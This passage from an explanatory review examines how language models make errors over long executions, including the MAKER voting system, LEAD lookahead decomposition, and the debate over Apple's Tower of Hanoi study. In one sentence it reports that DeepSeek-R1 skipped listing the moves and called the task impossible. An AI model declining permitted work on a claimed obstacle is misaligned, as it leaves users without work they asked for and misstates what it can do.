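| GPT-5 | 89% | 88% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 52% | 18% | 21% |

The frontier models lost little, though GPT-5 lost about six points on a similar set from 2025. Telling a model that the draft was wrong didn't remove the effect. In a number puzzle, the new attempts were closer in structure to the wrong draft than attempts made from scratch were.

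Qwen3-32B was apparently unaffected by earlier mistakes in Sinha and colleagues' study but badly affected in Cheng and colleagues' study. The most likely explanation is that the mistakes were of different kinds. Sinha and colleagues planted bare numbers from earlier turns, which a model can ignore. Cheng and colleagues supplied whole lines of reasoning about the problem the model had to solve, and a model that reads a wrong argument closely enough to check it may end up following part of it.

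*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) reports larger losses when the conversation already contains a wrong answer to the same question and the user doesn't correct it. Performance fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding across a group of models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The losses grew as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. This effect is related to self-conditioning but easier to explain, because the model can fail by repeating the earlier wrong answer, whereas each turn of the running sum needs a new answer.

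### Cleaning up the history

If old mistakes cause new ones, deleting them should help. Sinha and colleagues tried this on Gemma3 12B by keeping only the most recent turns in its context, and the model went longer before failing when they kept fewer turns. The method suits the running sum task because the model needs only the latest total. Deleting old turns also shortens the context, so the improvement may come as much from the shorter context as from removing the mistakes.

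Prompting models to verify their previous total at each turn, and to recalculate the whole sum if necessary, worked less well. This helped Gemma3 models in the early turns, but the checks used up their context, so the models failed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved. They often failed at the check itself, sometimes by making new arithmetic errors.

Majority voting also did only a little better than a single answer. Sinha and colleagues sampled several answers from Gemma3 12B at each turn and kept the most common one. This used about as many tokens in total as step-by-step reasoning would, but the model did much worse than when it reasoned step by step.

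Telling the model the correct value can correct the error, if someone knows that value. In Serval's experiment with the altered record number, a reminder of the true count before every message returned all 20 runs to the correct count, typically after one step. A single reminder was less reliable in a harder version, where irrelevant text before each message kept disrupting the count. Of the 15 runs that went wrong and received one reminder, only 4 then stayed correct to the end.

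Training on mistakes may also help. Nam and colleagues added artificial errors to the conversations used in reinforcement learning, and the resulting models did 43 to 60% better in contexts containing mistakes than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Removing a mistake from the history can also lower a model's accuracy when the mistake has changed something outside the text. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, collected 319 tasks in which an agent had saved a wrong value, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over. When a truthful note pointed out the error and gave the right value, the models got 66% of the next few values right, compared with 51% after a neutral note. When the researchers rewrote the history to show the agent saving the right value but left the wrong one in place, accuracy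 fell from 50% to 44%.

The same problem would arise with a Tower of Hanoi simulator. Deleting a bad move from the record doesn't put the disk back.

### How many steps fit in one answer?

In all these running-sum experiments, the model gets a turn for every word or small group of words, whereas the Apple study asked for a whole solution in one response. Sinha and colleagues also ran a test closer to Apple's, in which the model receives all the words at once and gives only the final total. They searched for the longest list that each model could add with at least 80% accuracy.

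Without writing out their reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get past six words. Models got much further with thinking. The table shows the results for four frontier models from 2025, along with the average error rate that would produce each result if a mistake were equally likely at every step.

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
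| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These figures are approximate because the team ran only 20 to 50 samples per frontier model to save money. Sampling error could explain the gap between Claude and Grok, but GPT-5's lead is too large for that.

No one seems to have published results on this test for the frontier models of 2026. The only rerun available is in *AI Hedonic Treadmill*, a personal blog post from December 2025, which used the original code on several cheaper models. With 500 steps, ten words per turn and thinking on, GLM-4 32B got 93% of its runs fully right, Grok 4 Fast 75% and gpt-oss-120b 49%. These numbers can't be compared with the ones in the table because the words arrived over many turns.

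Sinha and colleagues point out a weakness in the single-turn test. The order of addition doesn't matter, so a model could in theory look up all the values at once and add them in parallel instead of in hundreds of successive steps. Future models might learn to do this, and a long list would then be a poor test of their ability to carry out steps that depend on each other. The turn-by-turn version avoids the problem because the model doesn't see the words in advance.

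They therefore repeated the single-turn test with a chain of 2 × 2 matrices, whose product is harder to compute in parallel. No model could multiply even two matrices without writing out its working, but with thinking, the models again managed much longer chains.

In the Tower of Hanoi, each position follows from the one before, so a model that simulates the puzzle has to go through the moves in order. The binary rule gives any move from its number alone, so a model that had learned the rule and applied it could avoid working through the moves in order.

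### What this means for the Tower of Hanoi

Sinha and colleagues attribute the collapse in the Apple study to errors in execution. They argue that the models must have a correct plan because they make many correct moves before their first error. Apple's finding that supplying the algorithm didn't prevent the collapse also supports this explanation. But a correct start is weak evidence of a plan, since a model could be reproducing the start of a memorized solution. Sinha and colleagues also didn't test the puzzle themselves.

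The running sum is also simpler because it tells the model exactly what to add at each step, whereas a model solving the Tower of Hanoi has to work out the next move, even with the method in the prompt. *LEAD* found that when OpenAI's o4-mini made a mistake on the Tower of Hanoi, it had usually picked the wrong move and rarely misjudged the resulting position. In Checker Jumping, most errors were in writing out the new position, especially long rows of checkers of the same color. Applying a given rule incorrectly is still a failure of execution, but adding numbers doesn't test for it.

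Step counts from one task don't apply to another. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate on the running sum were constant, it would have a 50% chance of completing about 370 steps. *A model of errors in transformers* reports a fitted figure of only 130 moves for the same model on the Tower of Hanoi, even though the prompt gave a rule for every move.

The finding that thinking stops self-conditioning is consistent with the failures of thinking models in the Apple study, because thinking models still make mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues gave thinking models ten words per turn, their accuracy also fell over time, and larger models again stayed accurate for longer.

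More importantly, the cure applied to wrong answers from earlier turns, after the software had removed the thinking behind them. A model that solves the Tower of Hanoi in one response has no earlier turns. If it misplaces a disk while thinking, the mistake and all the later steps based on it stay in the context while it writes the rest. The results of Cheng and colleagues suggest that smaller reasoning models, at least, would have trouble ignoring the mistake. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, for example by planting a wrong move in a model's thinking and comparing how the model continues from the altered and unaltered versions.

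Errors may also become more likely without any earlier mistake. *The Deterministic Horizon* models the step error rate as a starting value plus a constant increase at each step. For GPT-4o on a permutation puzzle, the rate at step d is roughly

ε(d) = 0.02 + 0.001d

so it starts at about 2% and reaches 5% by step 30. The formula predicts about 77% accuracy on puzzles that need 10 steps and 34% on those that need 30, close to the measured 78% and 34%. A constant rate that gave 78% at 10 steps would give 47% at 30.

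The paper attributes the increase in errors to attention spreading more thinly as the working gets longer, but estimates that the measured spread accounts for only about a tenth of the increase. The model also had to find each solution, and longer solutions are harder to find, so some of the extra errors may come from planning.

*seqBench* (2025) found that models are more likely to make mistakes from the start when a problem is longer. A mistake at step 5 was much more likely when the problem took 80 steps than when it took 20. Neither past mistakes nor a long history of earlier steps can explain that difference. The same pattern would help explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks but often went wrong around move 100 with ten.

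Taller towers don't seem to make individual moves harder. Meyerson and colleagues asked models for one move at a time, each in a fresh context, and the error rate hardly changed as they added disks.

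## Can a system built on language models carry out a million steps without error?

A system built on language models can carry out a million steps without error if people have already broken the task into steps that the model usually gets right. In November 2025, a system called MAKER produced all 1,048,575 moves for a twenty-disk tower without a mistake, using a small non-reasoning model. A program prompted the model for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among its answers. The method fails when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer at a step. This happens in Checker Jumping, and later work has found a partial and expensive remedy.

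### One move per call

Meyerson and colleagues, at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, built MAKER around an ordinary program that repeatedly calls a language model. Each call starts with a fresh context, and the prompt contains the rules, the current position, the previous move and the strategy for an even number of disks. That strategy is to move disk 1 in a fixed cycle on every other move and, in between, to make the only legal move that doesn't involve disk 1. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, and the program copies that position into the next prompt.

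Late in the run, for example, disk 2 had just moved and disk 1 was on peg 0, on top of disk 4. The model identified disk 1 as the next to move, computed its next peg as peg 1, and wrote `[1, 0, 1]` and the new position. This reply was one of the shortest, at 256 tokens.

Single-step decomposition runs each step in a separate model call. Each call receives only the current state and the rules, so neither a growing context nor the model's earlier working can raise the error rate as the task goes on. A wrong position would still affect later steps, because the program would pass it to the next call.

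*LEAD*, by Denys Pushkin and Emmanuel Abbe, offers evidence that isolating the steps helps in itself. They compared single-step decomposition with a method that lets the model write as many moves as it can before a new call continues from the latest position. Both methods keep the context fairly short and supply the strategy, but single-step decomposition got much further on the Tower of Hanoi and on Checker Jumping. Accuracy on a puzzle also fell when the prompt asked for a two-checker warm-up first in the same response, even though the warm-up was a relevant example.

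But splitting the task isn't nearly enough for a million moves. If the model gets each move right with probability 0.998, its chance of getting all of them right is about 1 in 10⁹¹². The main benefit of splitting is that the program can check each move before making the next.

### Voting on each move

MAKER's program prompts the model for the same move several times and counts matching replies, which must agree on both the move and the resulting position. It accepts an answer once that answer has k more votes than any other. With k = 3, the move is settled if the first three replies match. If one of them differs, the count is 2 to 1, and two more votes for the leading answer settle the move at 4 to 1.

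The chance that a vote picks the right answer follows from a classic problem about two gamblers. Suppose each reply is right with probability p and all wrong replies are identical. This is the worst case for a given p, because different wrong answers would split the opposing vote. If the right answer wins after j wrong votes, it has j + k votes, and any particular order of those votes has probability p^(j+k)(1 − p)^j. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^j(1 − p)^(j+k). The right answer is therefore (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely to win as the wrong one, whatever the value of j. The probability that it wins is

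1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

A task of s steps succeeds only if every vote picks the right answer, so

task accuracy = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

With p = 0.998, a right reply is 499 times as likely as a wrong one, and the odds that a vote picks the right reply are 499^k to 1. The table applies these odds to twenty disks.

| Required lead k | Chance that a vote picks the wrong answer | Chance of solving twenty disks |
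|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 500 | about 10⁻⁹¹² |
| 2 | 1 in 249,000 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1 in 124 million | 99.2% |
| 4 | 1 in 62 billion | 99.998% |

A lead of two votes isn't enough, because about four in a million decisions would be wrong on average. A lead of three makes even one wrong decision unlikely over the whole run. It also requires few votes per move, approximately k/(2p − 1) on average, where k is the lead and p is the probability that a single vote is correct. Here that is 3.01 votes.

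### Why longer tasks need few extra votes

To reach a chosen task accuracy t, the required lead k must be at least

ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)

For a long task, this is very close to

(ln s − ln(−ln t)) / ln(p/(1 − p))

The required lead k grows very slowly with the number of steps s because it depends on s only through ln s. At p = 0.998, raising k by one makes a wrong decision 499 times rarer, so a task can be about 499 times longer with the same chance of success. A 95% chance of success requires a lead of three for twenty disks, four for thirty disks (about a billion moves), and five for forty disks (about a trillion moves).

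The total number of calls grows in proportion to s ln s. The program can request the votes for each move in parallel, so the running time grows only in proportion to s.

The cost grows much faster if each call has to produce many moves, because two replies then match only if they agree on every move. Suppose each call produces m moves, and c is the cost of generating one. Meyerson and colleagues estimate the total cost as

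csk / (p^(m−1)(2p − 1))

The important term is p^(m−1), the share of replies that match either the right answer or its most likely rival. The other replies are wasted because their mistakes come in different places, so they rarely match each other. With p = 0.998, about one reply in 7 is useful at 1,000 moves per call, one in 22,000 at 5,000 moves, and one in 500 million at 10,000 moves. Longer calls leave fewer votes to win, so k can be slightly smaller, but this saves very little by comparison.

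The formula also tends to overestimate the accuracy of long replies, because it assumes that the error rate per step stays constant as the model writes more. In the experiments on long executions, that rate usually rises.

### Discarding confused replies

Before counting a vote, MAKER's program discards any reply that is too long or badly formatted and requests another. The length limit for the twenty-disk run was 750 tokens. A reply must give the move as three whole numbers and the position as three lists that together contain each disk from 1 to 20 exactly once.

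The length limit is based on the idea that a model that takes a long time over such a simple decision has probably become confused. In one reply, the model wrote that disk 1 was on top of disk 2 but still treated disk 2 as free to move. It then found three legal moves where the strategy should leave exactly one. It rechecked the position repeatedly, at one point writing "Wait, maybe the stacks are not as we think", until it reached the 2,048-token limit used in that part of the run.

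Meyerson and colleagues found that around 10% of replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly one in 1,000 shorter replies. Long replies were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. Discarding them helped more at steps where the model tended to make a mistake more than once, which are the most dangerous steps for a voting system.

### The twenty-disk run

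The team first measured how often several models made errors on randomly chosen steps. The error rates hardly changed with the number of disks but differed between models. Reasoning models had little advantage. OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest mistakes, but some small models without reasoning training were comparable and much cheaper to run. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b had the lowest projected cost, but the team chose gpt-4.1-mini, the cheapest proprietary model for this job, because its online service was more reliable. They estimate that this saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. Some of the more expensive reasoning models would have cost more than gpt-4.1-mini even if they had made no mistakes and needed only one reply per move.

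Voting used three replies per move. At 256 or more tokens per reply, the run must have produced more than 800 million tokens, over 75 times as many as a list of the moves alone would take.

For each move, the program sampled the first reply at temperature zero and the others at 0.1, and accepted an answer once it led by three votes. All 1,048,575 moves were right. They would also have been right under a simpler rule that accepts the first answer to reach three votes. Three rounds of voting settled most moves, and the number still undecided then fell exponentially.

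The success formula assumes that mistakes are independent, which is doubtful at low temperatures. If a token has a 60% chance against a single rival at temperature 1, it has a 98% chance at temperature 0.1. When the rival is the right token, the model will make the same mistake nearly every time. To test this, the team ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random steps, and no step went wrong in both runs. An error rate of 0.2% would mean about 20 mistakes per run, and all 20 should have recurred if the prompt alone determined them, so most of the mistakes were not determined by the prompt alone. But a sample of 10,000 steps could easily miss a handful of steps in a million that go wrong nearly every time.

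The full run contained some correlated errors. If errors were independent, the first two replies should both have been wrong at no more than one or two steps. The team found many more of these double errors when they allowed long replies and used a parser that repaired bad formatting. The stricter filter removed some of them, but not all.

The worst step, number 10,241, took 18 rounds. Disk 1 was on peg 0, disk 13 was alone on peg 1, and peg 2 held a stack with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In the wrong replies, the model mistook disk 14 for the top disk on peg 2 and moved disk 13 there. Some of these replies listed disk 13 at the top of the stack and others at the bottom, so the program counted them as separate answers, which split the votes for the wrong move.

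Chance alone can't explain a vote that long. If every step had an error rate of 0.2%, the chance of even one step in the run needing more than seven votes would be only about one in five. Step 10,241 was much harder for this model than the average step, for no obvious reason. When the team drew more samples after the decision, the right answer continued to pull ahead. If a wrong answer had been slightly more common than the right one at that step, the run would probably have failed.

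### When voting makes things worse

Voting favors whichever answer the model gives most often. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. If voting continues until one answer leads by three, it selects the right answer 77% of the time, and with a required lead of ten, 98% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, those chances fall to 23% and 2%, so more votes make success less likely. Sampling again therefore doesn't help with hard steps, which the model gets wrong consistently.

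The Tower of Hanoi seems to have no such steps for the models tested, but in Checker Jumping, o4-mini gets some steps wrong more than half the time. With 13 checkers of each color, it tends to leave one red checker out of a long row, so the board it writes is a cell too short. GPT-5.2 tends to add an extra blue checker.

Pushkin and Abbe combined single-step decomposition with MAKER's voting rule and found that o4-mini failed with more than 11 checkers of each color, although the solution for 11 takes only 143 moves. The weaker gpt-4.1-mini had completed more than a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi with the same approach. Length evidently matters less here than whether the task contains a step that the model can't do.

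o4-mini was also tested on choosing moves without writing the new board, and on writing the new board after being told the move. With 32 votes per step, accuracy on the full task closely followed accuracy on writing the board, because at the hard steps the model could choose the right move but couldn't write the resulting board correctly.

This suggests a simpler solution than the one Pushkin and Abbe developed: a program could count the checkers and reject any board with one too few or too many. The right answer might then win the vote easily. MAKER's program has a similar filter, which rejects any position in which a disk is missing or appears twice. Pushkin and Abbe adopted MAKER's voting rule but apparently not this filter. They suggest giving each checker its own label, which might prevent the mistake, but leave that to future work.

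### Approaching a hard step from further back

The remedy that gives *LEAD* its name, lookahead-enhanced atomic decomposition, has the model predict several moves ahead from more than one starting point. For each move, the program works as follows:

1. It asks for the next move several times, usually as many times as there are checkers of one color. If all the replies agree, it accepts the answer.
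2. If they disagree, it asks for the next eight moves from the current position, and also for eight moves from the position before it.
3. It discards any prediction from the earlier position that contradicts the move already made, and asks again.
4. It takes from each remaining prediction the part that concerns the current move and counts that as one vote. It repeats the process until one answer leads by three.

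The model may detect a mistake when it continues from an impossible position. More importantly, the predictions for the same step come from different prompts, so they are less likely to share an error.

GPT-5.2's hardest step with 15 checkers of each color shows why this helps. The model got that step right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one step earlier, and 100% when it started two steps earlier. Accuracy barely changed over the eight moves of each prediction. This suggests that the model usually went wrong at the start, while copying the board from the prompt, and that a prediction that started correctly usually stayed correct.

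The table compares the success rates in Checker Jumping when the program used voting alone and when it used LEAD.

| Model | Checkers of each color | Moves | Voting alone | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
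| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 255 | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 288 | 0% | 60% |

GPT-5.2's results with voting alone are the clearest sign that hard steps, rather than length, cause these failures. The model nearly always solved puzzles with 14 or 16 checkers but rarely or never solved those with 13, 15 or 17. If the failures came only from mistakes accumulating over the moves, accuracy would fall steadily as the puzzle grew.

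LEAD helped most where voting had failed, but Qwen3 did worse with it at 14 checkers. On the largest puzzles for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3, so many replies contained the same mistake that the program often accepted a wrong answer in its first step. If a model is wrong 90% of the time, 17 replies will all be wrong about 17% of the time. Pushkin and Abbe therefore adjusted the method for these puzzles, drawing 70 replies per step from a pool of 70 that they had generated in advance. On an unknown task, someone using the method wouldn't know in advance where to use more votes.

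Using more than one starting point accounts for most of the improvement. When the program used only predictions from the current position, o4-mini's success rate fell from 56% to 4% with 12 checkers and from 76% to zero with 13. When the program kept the different starting points but didn't have the model look past the current move, the rates were 32% and 28%.

With o4-mini on the 13-checker puzzle, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per attempt, or about 36,000 for each of the 195 moves. Voting used 1.5 million and single-step decomposition used about 460,000.

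### Giving the model a stack

Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, used a different method to reach twenty disks. They trained a small transformer from scratch and stored the unfinished work in an external memory, which they call a structured context window. The model reads one block of this memory at a time.

In the version that solved twenty disks, the memory is a stack, a list from which the program always takes the top item. Each item is an instruction, such as "move three disks from peg 0 to peg 2". The model replaces that instruction with three smaller ones: move two disks to peg 1, move disk 3 to peg 2, and move the two disks from peg 1 to peg 2. The program puts these on the stack in the right order and gives the model the next one. Because the stack stores the remaining steps of the recursive method, the model doesn't have to keep track of them or of where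 the disks are.

The system solved every tower from one to twenty disks. The model always picked the most likely token, so it always gave the same answer to the same instruction. Each instruction names either a number of disks or a single disk, along with one of six arrangements of the pegs, so there are only about 240 different instructions for towers of up to twenty disks. Once the model answers all of these correctly, it can't make a mistake, however long the solution is.

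The result is therefore weaker evidence about length than the million moves make it seem. Futuhi and Sturtevant trained the model on instructions from towers of one to twenty disks and tested it on the same sizes, not on taller towers. They held out 15% of the instructions from training, so the model did have to fill some gaps.

An earlier version shows how much the choice of memory matters. In it, the model also had to write a pointer, a number that determined which block the program read next. Trained on towers of up to 15 disks, the model solved 92% of the towers on average when 5% of the instructions were held out, and 41% when half were held out. Most failures came from mistakes in the pointer arithmetic. When the program did this arithmetic instead, the success rate rose to 100%.

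An external memory doesn't help a model that can't do the individual steps. Futuhi and Sturtevant also trained a small model to search mazes with a stack, and it failed only one of 450 searches. They then replaced it with Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model about 778 times larger. It failed every search, usually at the first step, with thinking enabled or disabled.

### What the program does and what the model does

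In all three systems, a conventional program does part of the work that a model in the Apple study had to do alone.

| Job | MAKER | LEAD | Stack system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the method | people, in the prompt | people, in the prompt | people, in the training examples |
| Split the task into steps | people | people | model, using the method it was taught |
| Keep the state between calls | program | program | program |
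| Choose the next move | model | model | model |
| Work out the new position | model | model | not needed |
| Settle disagreements | program | program | not needed |

MAKER's program checks that no disk has gone missing, but not that a move is legal. The wrong answers at step 10,241 all placed disk 13 on top of disk 2, which is smaller, and a simple check would have caught this. The program also leaves the model to work out each new position, although it could have done this itself. So the model, with the help of the votes, made a million correct moves and a million correct updates to the position.

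But the program stored the position and ran for a fixed number of steps, so the model never had to remember anything from one move to the next, work out where it was in the solution, or decide when to stop. The model repeated one short task a million times with different numbers.

Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the company's own account of MAKER, describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan" and names planning as the next goal. Meyerson and colleagues took a small step toward that goal with a version that decides for itself how to split up a task. Some model calls propose ways to divide a problem into two simpler ones and combine the answers, and others vote on the proposals. With gpt-4.1-mini, this version multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error once the program required enough votes, and it got 95% of six-digit pairs right.

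## Does the collapse show that the models cannot reason?

The collapse doesn't show that the models can't reason, because someone who understands a procedure perfectly can still make a mistake while carrying it out hundreds of times. It shows that the reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't execute long procedures reliably without tools. Their failures on River Crossing are better evidence of bad reasoning, since that puzzle takes only a few moves, but some other models do much better on it.

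### The argument that it does

The argument has two premises:

1. Anyone who understands an algorithm can apply it to a problem of any size.
2. The models solve small towers but fail on larger ones, even with the algorithm in the prompt.

If both are true, the models don't understand the algorithm. People who argue this way usually add that the models must solve the small towers by matching patterns learned in training.

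The best-known version is Marcus's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (June 2025), which presents the Apple results as new evidence for a claim he has made since 1998, that neural networks handle examples similar to their training data but tend to break down on others. Marcus points out that a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn the puzzle, and that Herbert Simon solved it with an AI program in 1957. He also quotes a message from Iman Mirzadeh, one of the Apple paper's two lead authors, who wrote that, judging by the models' thoughts, "their process is not logical and intelligent", and denied that the team was holding the models to a standard that people don't meet.

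Shojaee and colleagues conclude only that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", and they acknowledge that their puzzles cover a narrow slice of reasoning tasks. Goedecke, who disputes the stronger claim that the models cannot reason, concedes that the paper states it outright only in its title.

### Can the written working be read as thought?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has a related objection. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) accept that thinking tokens make models more accurate, but deny that users can read the text as a record of how the model reached its answer.

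Their main evidence comes from transformers trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, the steps that a standard search algorithm took to solve it, and the resulting path. Because the algorithm follows exact rules, a program could check every step the trained model wrote. The validity of the steps was only loosely related to whether the path was correct. The team then trained models on examples in which the steps came from a different maze. Accuracy was high when the training data contained only correct steps or only swapped ones, and dipped only when it mixed the two.

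In another test, a model trained on complex mazes had to solve mazes with no walls between start and goal. It failed, often writing extremely long working and sometimes filling the context window. If the length of the working doesn't track difficulty, the drop in thinking tokens near the collapse is poor evidence for the limit on reasoning effort that the Apple team inferred from it.

The same doubt applies to the team's critics. DeepSeek-R1 did skip the work, but its remark that listing the moves was impossible, which Goedecke quotes, may not be the reason.

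It's unclear how far the maze results apply to large language models. In a later post about a similar paper, Goedecke doubts that a toy model supports broad conclusions, partly because reasoning probably requires language. The content of the working also seems to matter most in long executions. In Pai and Xian's checksum experiments, the model relied on its earlier reasoning to carry four numbers from call to call, and irrelevant text could hardly have served that purpose.

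### Would people do any better?

Goedecke asks how many people could work out a thousand moves correctly, and points out that nobody would say the people who fail can't reason. Chan expects he would fail to write out the 1,023 moves for ten disks by hand, and would write a script instead. If a person can understand the algorithm and still fail at ten disks, the first premise is false.

A simple calculation supports them. Suppose a person knows the method perfectly but, on average, writes one wrong move in every 500 without noticing. The table compares that person's chance of success with the accuracy that *Lost in Context* (2026) reports for two Claude models.

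| Disks | Moves | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Person who slips once in 500 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 98% | 100% | 94% |
| 6 | 63 | 92% | 96% | 88% |
| 7 | 127 | 74% | 82% | 78% |
| 8 | 255 | 41% | 55% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 8% | 16% | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% | under 0.1% |

All three decline over about the same range of sizes. A curve like this therefore can't distinguish a solver who lacks the method from one who knows it and occasionally slips. (Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better here than in the Apple study, where Marcus describes it as hardly ever getting eight disks right.)

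The rate of one slip in 500 is only an illustration, because nobody seems to have measured how often people make mistakes when writing out long solutions with pen and paper. Psychological tests of the puzzle are much too short. *Different delayed consequences of attaining a plateau phase* gave undergraduates four disks on a screen, which take 15 moves. *Influence of allelic variations in relation to norepinephrine and mineralocorticoid receptors* used five disks and stopped people after five minutes. *Cognitive representation of "musical fractals"* has the scoring closest to Apple's, since it scored people by the length of the hardest problem they solved without a mistake, but its participants also moved disks on a screen. A pen-and-paper test would be easy to run, since writing out the ten-disk solution at five seconds a move would take less than an hour and a half.

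A screen or a wooden toy makes the puzzle easier by showing where the disks are. A reader commenting on Chan's essay argues that this is why children can solve a toy tower, and that writing an error-free list of moves from a verbal description is a different task. But when Su and colleagues gave two non-reasoning models a simulated board, the models failed on smaller towers than they did without one. The board would presumably have helped a person, so the comparison with people has a weakness here too.

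Marcus grants that people have trouble with long problems, but replies that we build machines to do what we can't. Cars have more stamina than people, and calculators don't make arithmetic errors. That is a reasonable standard for a useful machine, but failing to meet it doesn't support the claim that the models can't reason. He also argues in his earlier essay that people often fail for lack of memory, and that a system with gigabytes of memory shouldn't. But a model has to keep track of the disks through the text in its context, much as a person does with paper.

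### Knowing a procedure and carrying it out

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows how to do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. Chan makes a similar distinction, arguing that a limit on executing thousands of steps by hand is very different from an inability to reason in general. As evidence that the models understand the puzzle, Chan notes that they can explain the solution and write a program for it. But the puzzle is famous, so a model could have memorized both the explanation and the program.

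The distinction can also become an excuse, because someone could attribute any failure to performance. To prevent this, the distinction has to lead to predictions. If a model knows the rule for choosing a move, its error rate shouldn't depend much on the height of the tower, and help with the bookkeeping should remove most of its failures. Marcus's account predicts more errors as towers become less familiar.

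The million-step experiment by Meyerson and colleagues is evidence of competence, since the error rate per move hardly depended on the height of the tower. A twenty-disk solution passes through more than a million positions, most of which probably did not appear in any model's training data. But the prompt supplied the rule, so the experiment shows only that a small model can apply a simple rule to a tall tower, not that it can find the rule or manage the recursion.

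The mistakes are harder to interpret. *LEAD* links o4-mini's trouble with writing out the board in Checker Jumping to a known weakness of transformers in copying long runs of identical symbols, so those errors look like copying mistakes. On the Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, the same model usually erred by choosing the wrong move. This was rare, but it is closer to a lapse in reasoning.

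Mirzadeh stressed to Marcus that supplying the algorithm didn't help the models. Goedecke finds this unsurprising, because the algorithm appears so often in training data that the models already know it. The result fits both views, since supplying the algorithm wouldn't help a model that can't follow algorithms or one that already knows the algorithm but keeps making mistakes when executing it.

Chan also rejects the idea that reasoning is all or nothing. People catch balls without solving differential equations, and most mathematicians rely heavily on intuition. On this view, a model might begin by memorizing examples, then learn shallow rules of thumb, and eventually learn rules that work much more widely. Kambhampati's position is fairly close to this. In a message that Marcus quotes, he describes reasoning models as learning to approximate the steps of an algorithm over longer and longer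 runs. He and Chan both expect the models' methods to work up to a point, and they differ mainly over whether to call this reasoning.

### A hundred correct moves, and then only four

In the Apple study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks but only about four in River Crossing. The first result is hard to explain if the models cannot reason, and the second is hard to explain if they fail only because the solutions are long.

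If the models only match patterns, the hundred correct moves need an explanation. The model may have recited them. The ten-disk solution begins by moving nine disks to the spare peg, which in turn begins by moving eight disks to the target peg. Its first 255 moves are therefore the eight-disk solution, and a model that had memorized that solution would get at least that far into a ten-disk tower before going wrong.

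However, recitation can't explain every long run of correct moves. In *A model of errors in transformers*, Gemini 2.5 Pro also managed long runs, even though shuffled labels made a memorized list useless. The prompt supplied the rule, so the model may have learned only the pattern of following rules like this one, but it's hard to see how that differs from being able to follow them.

Slips in execution alone are unlikely to explain why the models failed after four moves in River Crossing. A model that errs once in a hundred moves would complete the 11 crossings for three pairs about 90% of the time. The models had to find a plan for this puzzle, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet misapplied the rule about agents even with two pairs. Failing to find a plan and misapplying a rule are failures of reasoning in the ordinary sense. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few examples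 of the puzzle. This is close to Marcus's explanation, and River Crossing is his strongest evidence.

But this case applies only to particular models. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the same three-pair puzzle.

### What the proofs of 2026 change

Goedecke argued in 2025 that the Tower of Hanoi was the wrong test because it requires computer-like rule-following more than the kind of reasoning that mathematics needs. AI companies had trained reasoning models on mathematics and code, not puzzles. Goedecke compared judging the models by puzzles to concluding that language models had made no progress because they hadn't become much better at writing Petrarchan sonnets.

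Later events support this objection. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open math problem, in one attempt. In November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

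Marcus's *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* (June 2025) approvingly quoted a description of language models as "decent solvers of already solved problems". That description no longer fits. Pattern matching can't explain these proofs unless the term includes combining known ideas into new arguments, which is a large part of what mathematicians do.

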